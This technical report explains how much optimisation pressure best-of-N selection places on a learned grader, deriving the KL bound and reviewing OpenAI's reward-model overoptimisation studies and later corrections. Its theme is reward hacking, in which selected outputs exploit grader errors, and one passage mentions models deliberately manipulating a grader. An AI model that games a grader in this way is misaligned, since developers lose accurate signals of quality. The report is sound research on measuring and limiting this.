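# How much optimisation pressure best-of-N selection puts on a learned grader

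## What best-of-N selection does to a model's outputs

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program samples N answers to the same prompt, scores each with an automated grader, and keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers also call it reranking or rejection sampling. It works with almost any model, and a single number, N, controls how strongly it selects.

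The *base policy* is the model that supplies the candidates. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each candidate is an independent draw from that distribution. The *grader* is the automated scorer used to pick the winning candidate. It can be a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer), a second language model acting as judge, a verifier that checks a calculation, or a suite of software tests. The number it gives an output is the *grader score*, also called the proxy reward because it stands in for the *true reward*, the harder-to-observe quality that the grader's builders wanted to measure.

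Best-of-N selection works much like choosing a restaurant by its star rating. Walking into a random restaurant in a large city corresponds to one draw from the base policy. Best-of-N corresponds to looking up N random restaurants and going to the one with the highest rating. The rating is the grader score, and the quality of the meal is the true reward. Restaurants with higher ratings mostly serve better meals, so looking up five beats looking up one. But suppose a few owners have bought perfect ratings. A visitor who looks up five restaurants will seldom find one of these. A visitor who looks up a thousand probably will, and will then eat there because no honestly rated restaurant scores higher.

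Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao started from this law in a 2022 OpenAI post on reward models. People need time to judge how helpful or accurate an answer is, so developers optimise a proxy that is quicker to evaluate and have to avoid optimising it too far. *Overoptimisation* is the range in which more selection still raises the grader score but lowers the true reward.

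When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, with and without best-of-N selection by a learned grader. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 77.2% of them, averaged over ten trials. When Anthropic instead sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded the patches that broke the visible tests in the repository, and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest, the score rose to 82.0%.

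OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a small "critic" model that scores the whole record of a coding agent's work and can choose among eight attempts. On problems where at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed, the critic's pick was correct 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random pick. The gain over the full benchmark would be smaller, since selection can't change the result when all eight attempts succeed or all fail.

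The critic's training explains why it is far from a perfect judge. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 150,000 segments of real use, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent signalled that it had finished. They could measure how much of the agent's code survived into the final merged version for only 4% of the segments. They therefore used a language model to label every segment for 24 features, such as misread instructions or skipped tests, and trained the critic to predict both the features and the outcome. On outcomes from real use, the critic reached an AUC of 0.69, which means it scores a successful segment above a failed one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

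A grader like this one is useful but often wrong, and best-of-N returns whichever output the grader ranks first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, warns that a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the grader's errors. Setting a limit on N based on this warning requires a measure of how much selection pressure a given N applies.

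### Measuring the distance from the base policy

*Optimisation pressure* is a name for how strongly a procedure has selected outputs for grader score. Researchers commonly measure it by the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) between the outputs after selection and the outputs of the base policy. The calculation starts from the *density ratio* of each output y: how many times likelier y is after selection than before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, taken over the outputs that selection returns:

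KL = average of log [ p_selected(y) / p_base(y) ], with y drawn from p_selected

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0 nats.

Suppose the visitor draws restaurants at random until one is in the top eighth by rating, and eats there. Each restaurant in the top eighth becomes eight times as likely to be chosen and the others are never chosen, so the divergence is log 8, or 2.08 nats. OpenAI gives the general rule that taking the first sample that falls in some set gives a divergence of minus the log of the set's probability under the base policy. Each additional nat therefore means that the target set's probability is smaller by a factor of e, about 2.72.

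The same unit applies to training. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning against a grader usually keeps the new model near the old one. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, formulates this as maximising expected reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the base policy stays below a fixed number. Such a limit, set in advance, is a *KL budget*. One reason for it, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, is that a small divergence implies that most of the base model's abilities survive. Another is that if the grader is reasonably accurate on the sort of outputs the base policy produces, staying close to that policy may keep the grader's errors small.

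### Deriving the formula

The divergence for best-of-N selection follows from N in four steps, so it doesn't have to be estimated from data. The derivation assumes that scores vary continuously and that no two outputs have the same score.

The first step is to replace each output's score with its rank u, the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. An output at u = 0.5 is the median, and one near u = 1 is among the highest-scoring the model can produce. Whatever the grader's scale, the ranks of outputs drawn from the base policy are uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the draws land in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. Ranking keeps the candidates in the same order, so best-of-N still selects the same one.

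The winner's rank is the largest of the N ranks, so it is below t only if all N ranks are. Each rank is below t with probability t, and the draws are independent, so the winner's rank is below t with probability t^N. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winner's rank, which is N u^(N-1) at rank u.

The third step compares this density with the base policy's. Under the base policy, rank is uniform and has density 1 everywhere, so N u^(N-1) is the ratio of the two densities. With N = 4, the best output becomes four times as likely, the median output half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5), and an output at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as likely. No output becomes more than N times as likely. Best-of-N also cannot return anything the base policy would never produce, because it only selects from the base policy's samples.

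The last step averages the logarithm of the ratio over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N-1) · log( N u^(N-1) ) du

The logarithm splits into log N + (N-1) log u. The first part is a constant, and its average is log N. The second part is N-1 times the average of log u over the winners. Integration by parts gives that average:

∫₀¹ N u^(N-1) log u du = [ u^N log u ]₀¹ - ∫₀¹ u^(N-1) du = 0 - 1/N

Adding the two parts gives

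K_N = log N - (N-1)/N

Mroueh derives the same expression using exponentially distributed variables instead of uniform ranks, and shows that it is exact when each output has a different score and the scores are continuous. A language model has only finitely many outputs of a given length, and Beirami and colleagues proved that for such a model the formula is only an upper bound. This report therefore calls K_N the *best-of-N bound*.

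### Why the answer is not simply log N

According to OpenAI, picking the best of N outputs is roughly equivalent to keeping only the top 1/N of the model's outputs. That strict cut would give a divergence of exactly log N. Best-of-N is a looser filter, so its divergence is smaller, at log N − (N−1)/N.

Best-of-N can return an output from below the top 1/N, which a strict cut never does. This happens when all N candidates miss the top 1/N, which has probability (1 - 1/N)^N. That probability is 25% for N = 2 and 34% for N = 8, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as N grows. Within the top 1/N, the density ratio falls from its maximum of N to about N/e at the lower edge.

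The correction is half a nat for N = 2 and approaches one nat as N grows. For large N, selecting the best of N therefore comes to about log N - 1 nats, or log(N/e), which is the same as a strict cut that keeps the top e/N of outputs. By this measure, selecting the best of 1,000 is as selective as keeping the top 2.7 in a thousand.

| N | log N (strict cut at the top 1/N) | Correction, (N-1)/N | K_N in nats |
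|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The KL divergence grows logarithmically with N. Doubling N doubles the number of outputs to generate but adds only log 2 - 1/(2N) to the divergence, which is always less than 0.7 nats. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times as many outputs and adds about 2.7 nats. Reaching a divergence of K nats takes about e^(K+1) candidates, or roughly 60,000 for 10 nats.

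OpenAI compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. In the settings its researchers had studied by 2022, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true reward began to fall. They concluded that best-of-N suits only small amounts of optimisation. Small amounts can still help considerably. In WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of four answers (0.64 nats) significantly increased human preference for the output, and the best-of-64 version (3.17 nats) outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI noted that part of this advantage may have come from the best-of-64 version visiting many more websites. It also cautioned that a nat is not equivalent across the two methods, since best-of-N gained more per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences.

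### The grader is missing from the formula

The derivation uses the grader only to rank the outputs. K_N therefore depends only on N, and an experimenter can calculate it before scoring any outputs.

The true reward after selection has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from N alone. OpenAI's post describes an efficient way to estimate it, which is to draw more than N outputs, measure the true reward of each, sort them by grader score, and count how many of the possible groups of N each output would win. With five outputs and N = 2, there are ten pairs. The top output wins four of them, the next wins three, then two, then one, and the lowest wins none. Weighting the true rewards by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and adding them up estimates the average true reward under best-of-2 selection. The same five measurements can be used for other values of N.

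Three imaginary graders that each select the best of 16 outputs all have a K_N of 1.84 nats, but their winners beat a fresh draw from the base policy at very different rates. The first grader ranks outputs perfectly by true reward, and its winner beats a fresh draw 16 times in 17, or 94% of the time. Beirami and colleagues show that N/(N+1) is the highest win rate that best-of-N can achieve. The second assigns every possible output a fixed random score. Its winners are just as far from the base policy, but because the scores are unrelated to quality, they beat a fresh draw half the time on average. The third ranks outputs in exactly the wrong order, and its winner beats a fresh draw 6% of the time.

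The random grader's scores must be fixed in advance. If it drew a new random score at every call, the winner would be an ordinary draw from the base policy, so the actual divergence would be zero and 1.84 nats would be only an upper bound.

Work on the OpenHands critic provides real counterparts to these imaginary graders. Wang and colleagues also trained critics on benchmark data alone. On outcomes from real use, those critics had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and they could even make selection on SWE-bench worse. For eight independent attempts, K_N is 1.20 nats whether selection uses the good critic or a harmful one.

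The formula omits both the size of a grader's errors and how common the misjudged outputs are. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad but the grader scores it above every good output. Best-of-16 selection (1.84 nats) then returns a bad output 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 (5.91 nats) does so 63% of the time. If one output in ten is like this, best-of-16 returns a bad output 81% of the time. That is more often than best-of-1,000 does in the first case, even though the formula gives best-of-16 a lower value.

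*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues more generally that distance from the base policy alone cannot rank procedures by how exposed they are to a grader's mistakes. A procedure that moves far from the base policy may move in a direction where the grader stays accurate, while a small move can make outputs that the grader misjudges much more likely.

Best-of-N selection makes no output more than N times likelier than it was under the base policy. A flaw that appears in one base output in a thousand can therefore appear in at most 16 selected outputs in a thousand when N is 16, however highly the grader scores it. This bound holds for any grader, but it limits only how often a flaw occurs, not how bad it is, and it depends on the base policy's own flaw rate. K_N includes neither that rate nor the grader's quality, so a developer relying on a KL budget would also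 need to know at least how often the base policy produces flaws and how harmful they could be.

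## OpenAI's experiments with learned reward models

OpenAI's researchers first used KL divergence to restrain a model during training, and only later as a measure of how much optimisation they had done. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They asked people to compare pairs of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty:

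score − β · log [ p_trained(y) / p_base(y) ]

The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, and β sets how much each nat reduces the reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the model from settling on a single kind of summary and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compares policies trained with different values of β, the KL penalty coefficient, which put them at different distances from the base policy. People compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves. The lightly optimised policies improved on the base policy. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base policy,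 and best-of-N would need about 10^109 candidates to reach the same divergence.

The same team also used best-of-N to compare graders. Because best-of-N depends only on how a grader ranks the samples, it can compare graders that score on different scales. They selected among up to 2,048 summaries (6.6 nats) with three reward models and with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

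When best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward-model score, people judged their summaries about equally good, but the reinforcement-learning policy was farther from the base policy in KL divergence. This result already counted against using KL to compare methods. A footnote to the comparison gives the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N−1)/N, and the later OpenAI work takes the formula from that footnote.

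*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base policy's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-learning model. Combining the two methods added little to selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested that the gap might be due to the extra browsing that best-of-64 allowed and to the reward model's training data. Most of that data came from the base policy and from best-of-N, so the reward model may have been harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning.

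Hilton and Gao's 2022 post for OpenAI used KL divergence to define the amount of optimisation. Their comparison of 10 nats for reinforcement learning with 60,000 samples for best-of-N relies on that definition. Gao, answering questions online as leogao, later wrote that the team had used KL mostly because earlier work on reinforcement learning did. He added that it limits how much a model's output scores can change.

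### One pool of outputs for every N

The earlier example with five outputs and N = 2 used an estimator that Nakano and colleagues published for WebGPT. It greatly reduces the sampling needed. Without it, 100 outputs would be enough for only ten runs of best-of-10 or two runs of best-of-50.

The general formula covers a pool of M outputs, sorted by grader score from 1 (lowest) to M (highest). Output i wins a group of N only if the other N−1 members all come from the i−1 outputs below it. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from m, the estimate is

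average true reward under best-of-N ≈ Σ [ C(i−1, N−1) / C(M, N) ] × (true reward of output i)

with the sum running from i = N to i = M. Each group of N is a fair sample from the base policy, which makes the average over all groups an unbiased estimate.

In a pool of 100, the top output has a weight of 0.10 for N = 10 and the next has 0.091, so many outputs contribute to the estimate. For N = 50, the top two have weights of 0.50 and 0.25, so the estimate depends mostly on them. It is still unbiased but becomes noisy as N approaches the pool size.

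Nakano and colleagues estimated the true reward with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the human comparisons. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to N = 64. They expected the second model to overestimate the true reward at large enough N, because heavy selection against the first reward model would eventually exploit the second one too.

### A gold reward model in place of people

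Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes a very large number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges. The paper is still the standard reference on the subject, and *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's current course calls it seminal.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions, and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They trained the graders, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

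The researchers then optimised against each grader, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. The base policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

The paper lists the answers that a grader with 12 million parameters chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With both 100 and 1,000 candidates, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it chose an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged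 over many prompts. A limit on optimisation based on those curves therefore reflects average quality, and answers to some prompts will get worse well before the average does.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues treated KL as a squared distance and plotted the gold score R against its square root, d = √KL. They found that a simple formula fitted each method:

best-of-N: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

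The coefficients a and b are positive, are fitted separately for each method, and depend on the grader. In the best-of-N formula, a is the initial gain per unit of d, and b controls how quickly that gain shrinks with further selection.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. This is better evidence than a fit to existing data, although it comes from one experimental set-up. The reinforcement-learning formula wrongly implies an infinitely steep gain near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

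For best-of-N, the distance d that the outputs moved was calculated from N with the formula K_N, not measured. The best-of-N curve therefore shows gold score as a function of N, with N converted to units of KL.

Gao and colleagues linked the two coefficients to different kinds of grader error. If a grader's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Noise of this kind would lower the coefficient a, but stronger selection would never reduce the true reward. The researchers attributed the downturn, and so most of b, to outputs unlike those in the grader's training data. For example, a grader trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. When a commenter doubted that the two effects could be cleanly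 separated, leogao agreed that the division was partly blurry.

### Finding the peak and converting it to N

The best-of-N curve is a parabola, R = a d − b d². Its slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/2b. Squaring gives the KL divergence at the peak, and substituting d back into the curve gives the score there:

KL at the peak = (a/2b)²

gold score at the peak = a²/4b

Since K_N is close to log N − 1 for large N, the best number of samples is approximately

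N at the peak ≈ exp[ (a/2b)² + 1 ]

Gao and colleagues plotted their coefficients without listing the values, so the numbers below are illustrative. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples. For a slightly more robust grader, with b = 0.20, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

| N | K_N in nats | Gold score if b = 0.25 | Gold score if b = 0.20 |
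|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 147 | 4.00 | **1.00** | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 0.94 | **1.25** |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Reducing b by a fifth multiplies the best N by almost ten, because the best N grows exponentially with the square of a/b. Small errors in the fitted coefficients therefore make the best N very uncertain.

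Missing the peak loses little of the gain on these curves, though. With b = 0.25, 16 samples achieve 90% of the best possible gain, and using 1,400 samples instead of the optimal 147 loses only 6% of it. The gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence, which here is 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. If a real grader follows a curve like this, a developer who wants good average quality can choose a moderate N without knowing exactly where the peak is. But the curve shows only average quality, which can hide rare but serious failures.

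### Larger graders and more data

Larger graders gave better results when the base policy and training data were held fixed. For best-of-N, both a and b changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the grader's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same a for every size and vary only b. In both cases b fell as the grader grew, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as a steady improvement in robustness. From these trends, they could predict the highest gold score attainable with a grader of a given size.

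More training data also improved graders of every size, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they did little better than guessing. Larger graders generally improved faster once past that point.

Training on more comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A grader that guesses at random has a test loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, and going through the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, with no change in the gold score. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold scores. The amount of data affected a and b less regularly than the grader's size did. A later section discusses a 2026 study that examines the effect of data more closely.

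Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that graders with equal test loss held up equally well at N = 1,000, regardless of their combination of size and data. Developers already measure test loss, so it would be convenient if that alone showed how much selection a grader could withstand.

OpenAI also replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter base policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better outputs and gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between grader and gold scores was also almost the same. This suggests that a budget found with a small model might carry over to a larger one that uses the same grader. But the comparison covers only two policy sizes, and leogao described the evidence as very preliminary.

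### Why one budget doesn't fit every method

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its highest gold score, and also for that score to decline afterwards. Gao and colleagues attributed this to best-of-N searching close to the base policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

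"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. One reason is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the grader score nor the true reward. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the base policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and training makes the model always use the same one. Each place adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence, for a total of 13.9 nats. The answers are no better or worse, but best-of-N would need almost three million samples to produce that much divergence.

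Conversely, a small, targeted change can do a lot of damage. Suppose one output in a thousand has a flaw that the grader rewards. A training method could raise that share to one in ten with a divergence of only 0.37 nats, by making flawed outputs more likely while keeping the relative probabilities of the other outputs the same. Best-of-4 selection has a higher divergence, 0.64 nats, but could raise the share to at most four in a thousand.

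A single KL budget for both methods would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. If a developer limited best-of-N to the 10 nats that reinforcement learning reached in OpenAI's earlier work, the limit would allow 60,000 samples. By then, selection with the b = 0.25 grader in the table would have lost a third of its peak gain. A limit of 4 nats, where best-of-N peaks with that grader, could stop reinforcement learning long before it had achieved most of its benefit. Each method needs its own budget, measured with the grader it will use.

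Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the grader score instead of KL. This agrees with the earlier summarisation result, where equal reward-model scores corresponded to similar quality. The match wasn't exact, because reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in grader score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N.

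The experiments also tested the KL penalty that Stiennon's team had used. Changing its strength didn't change the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given divergence, so in this respect the penalty worked like stopping the training early. The penalty did raise the grader score at each divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers were less confident in this result than in their others, because it seemed sensitive to the training settings.

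### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is correct by definition in these experiments, which removes one of the main difficulties of real grading. leogao listed three gaps between a trained model and what people want: the grader may fail on unfamiliar outputs, it may not capture its training data accurately, and the data may not reflect what people intended. The experiments cover the first two gaps but not the third. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole answer above the usual answer, "A sponge", so the experiment counts a move from the sponge to the pothole as an improvement.

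The graders' training labels were also less noisy than human labels. They always favoured the output that the gold model scored higher, whereas people often disagree about which output is better. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

Another limitation is that the graders and the gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared some mistakes. If a grader and the gold model both overrate a certain kind of answer, selection will favour it and the harm will not show up in the gold score. In the conference version, published the following year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) added that their method can give only a lower bound on overoptimisation. They expected the underestimate to get worse as the grader approached the gold model in size, and their largest grader was half as big as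 the gold model.

All the reported curves come from one set of instruction-following tasks, although the researchers found that results on WebGPT's questions looked similar. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. Even without such manipulation, a developer who based a best-of-N limit on the peak in the gold model's score would probably set it too high, because that score doesn't capture some of the harm that people would notice.

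## Prompts with only a few likely answers

Stiennon et al. and Gao et al. treated log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence of their best-of-N outputs. Beirami et al. showed in a 2024 preprint, published at ICML in 2025, that the formula gives only an upper bound for a language model. The actual divergence is far lower for some prompts.

Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half, and a grader that always scores the same one higher. Best-of-N returns the lower-scored answer only if all N candidates are that answer, which has probability 1/2^N. The other answer starts at one half and can at most double in probability, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. Its exact value is

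KL = log 2 − h(1/2^N)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| N | Chance of returning the lower-scored answer | Actual KL in nats | K_N in nats |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.002% | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | practically 0 | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

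Beyond about 16 candidates, further sampling changes almost nothing about this model's answers, but K_N keeps growing without limit.

### Why the formula overstates the divergence

The derivation of K_N gave every output its own rank u between 0 and 1, which works if each output has a negligible probability. An output with a substantial probability p instead covers an interval of ranks of width p. In the two-answer model, the lower-scored answer covers the ranks from 0 to 0.5 and the higher-scored one covers the rest.

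Drawing an output is then the same as drawing u uniformly and returning whichever output covers it, and best-of-N uses the largest of N such draws. An output that covers the ranks from a to b therefore wins with probability b^N − a^N, and its density ratio is

(b^N − a^N) / (b − a)

This ratio is the average of the old ratio, N u^(N−1), over the stretch. With N = 4, the old ratio rises from 0.5 at the middle rank to 4 at the top, and its average over the upper half is 1.875. K_N includes that rise in the divergence, although u = 0.6 and u = 0.9 produce the same answer.

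Replacing varying ratios by their average never raises the KL divergence. The divergence is the average of r log r under the base policy, where r is the density ratio. Because the curve r log r bends upwards, its value at the average ratio is never more than the average of its values. Applying this to each output's stretch and summing over outputs gives KL ≤ K_N. The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that the model has finitely many outputs and that no two have the same score. The bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over any set of prompts.

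### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the actual divergence can fall below the formula:

K_N − KL ≤ 2N(N−1) × Σ p(y)²

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws from the base policy are identical. There are N(N−1)/2 pairs among N candidates, so the limit equals four times the expected number of identical pairs. A developer can roughly estimate the limit by counting the identical pairs in a sample of N candidates and multiplying by four.

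The sum is never more than the largest output probability, which gives a simpler limit of 2N(N−1) times that probability. If no answer to a prompt has a probability above one in a million, K_N is within 0.0005 nats of the actual divergence for best-of-16, but the limit for best-of-1,000 is almost 2 nats. Beirami and colleagues point out that the derivation in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* relied on an unstated assumption that repeats are rare.

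The gap becomes large when the top-scoring answer is common. Let p be that answer's probability under the base policy. Once N is well above 1/p, the selected answer is nearly always the top-scoring one, and the divergence settles at log(1/p). Since K_N is about log N − 1, the gap is about log(Np) − 1. In the two-answer model with N = 1,000, this gives log 500 − 1, or 5.2 nats, which matches the table.

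The divergence can also level off and then rise again. In one of the paper's examples, the top-scoring of five answers has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. With 100 candidates, selection almost always returns the best of the four common answers, and the divergence is 1.4 nats. With 1,000 candidates, it is still only 1.8 nats. The rare answer then begins to appear regularly, and the divergence reaches 5.7 nats at 10,000 candidates and 9.2 nats at 100,000. K_N rises steadily from 3.6 to 10.5 nats over the same range.

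### Estimating the actual divergence

An exact calculation would need the probability and score of every possible output, which is impractical for a language model. Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimate that uses only p, the base policy's probability of the selected answer. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens gives p.

If an answer has probability p in a single sample, it appears at least once among N candidates with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, so selection returns it with at most that probability. Averaging the log of the ratio of that probability to p over the returned answers gives an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is too high by about (N−1)/N when repeated answers are rare.

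The final estimate removes this excess by treating the returned answer as the top-scoring one, covering the ranks from 1−p to 1, and everything below it as continuous. With q = (1−p)^N, the chance that the answer never appears, the estimate is

q · [ log N + (N−1) log(1−p) − (N−1)/N ] + (1−q) · log[ (1−q)/p ]

In the two-answer model with N = 4, this estimate is 0.50 nats, compared with an actual divergence of 0.46 and the formula's 0.64. The estimate never exceeds K_N. It would be a proven upper bound on the divergence if p were the probability of the true top-scoring answer. Because p is instead the probability of the returned answer, Beirami and colleagues only conjecture that the estimate's average is an upper bound, though the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated tests.

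The new estimate was tested on the 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. The four prompts asked it to turn a sentence into a yes/no question, describe what a motherboard does, name the capital of France and give three tips for staying healthy. The grader score was the answer's log-likelihood under Gemma in one set of runs and its negative length in another, so that shorter answers scored higher. On two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", Gemma's answers varied little. For these prompts, K_N was already loose at about 20 candidates, and the new estimate was much closer to a tighter upper bound.

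The researchers picked these four prompts by hand, so the results show that the problem occurs with a real model but not how often it occurs. The likelihood grader also made a large gap more likely, because it gave Gemma's most probable answer the highest score.

A more recent estimate uses only the grader's scores. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probabilities that rise with the score. The estimate is log N minus the entropy of those probabilities. Its average is never below the actual divergence and is less than log 2 above the value that the divergence approaches for large N.

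As soft best-of-N approaches ordinary best-of-N, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring candidates, and the estimate becomes log(N/k), where k is the number of candidates tied for the top score. In the two-answer model with N = 16, about half the candidates tie for the top score, and the estimate averages 0.73 nats. If all N scores differ, the estimate is log N, which is higher than K_N. A developer could therefore use whichever of the two is lower.

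Phan and colleagues also tested how the divergence depends on which outputs the grader prefers. They used a base policy with only eight outputs, so they could calculate the divergence exactly, and moved the high scores from common outputs to rare ones. The divergence was small when the grader preferred common outputs and much larger when it preferred rare ones. An earlier bound from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) stayed the same, because it depends only on N, the range of the scores and how strongly selection favours high scores.

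### The effect on win rates

Repeated answers also lower the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting as half a win. The N candidates and the fresh draw are N+1 outputs from the same policy. If all their scores differ, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the fresh draw wins one time in N+1 and the win rate reaches its limit of N/(N+1).

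In the two-answer model, half of all fresh draws are the preferred answer itself and can only tie with it, so the win rate never exceeds 75%. By comparison, N/(N+1) is 94% for N = 16. In general, the win rate approaches 1 − e/2 as N grows, where e is the probability of drawing the preferred answer. Beirami and colleagues proved that the win rate falls short of N/(N+1) by at most (N−1)/2 times the chance that two draws are identical.

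A published curve that plots quality against K_N can overstate how far best-of-N is from the base policy but can't understate it, so the actual trade-off is at least as good as the plotted one. Gao and colleagues' best-of-N peaks may lie at a somewhat lower KL divergence than they reported, but the number of samples at each peak is unaffected.

Best-of-N also achieves a high average grader score for its KL divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when that score is exactly the highest possible. For single-token outputs, this requires continuous scores with a particular exponential distribution. When they applied the same scores to a finite vocabulary of equally likely tokens, the mismatch with the optimal policy shrank with the square of the vocabulary size.

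### Assumptions, and graders with random noise

K_N is valid for N independent draws from one fixed base policy, followed by one selection. If a sampler instead spreads its candidates so that exactly one lands in each of N equal parts of the ranking, the winner always comes from the top 1/N, and the divergence can reach log N, almost a nat above K_N. An agent that reads its first attempt before writing a second violates these assumptions more seriously, because the second attempt isn't a draw from the base policy.

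The fixed base policy includes the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. If a developer raises the temperature to get more diverse candidates, K_N measures the distance from the model at the higher temperature. Selecting again after each part of an answer requires a larger bound, which a later section covers. Sampling until an output passes a threshold follows a different formula.

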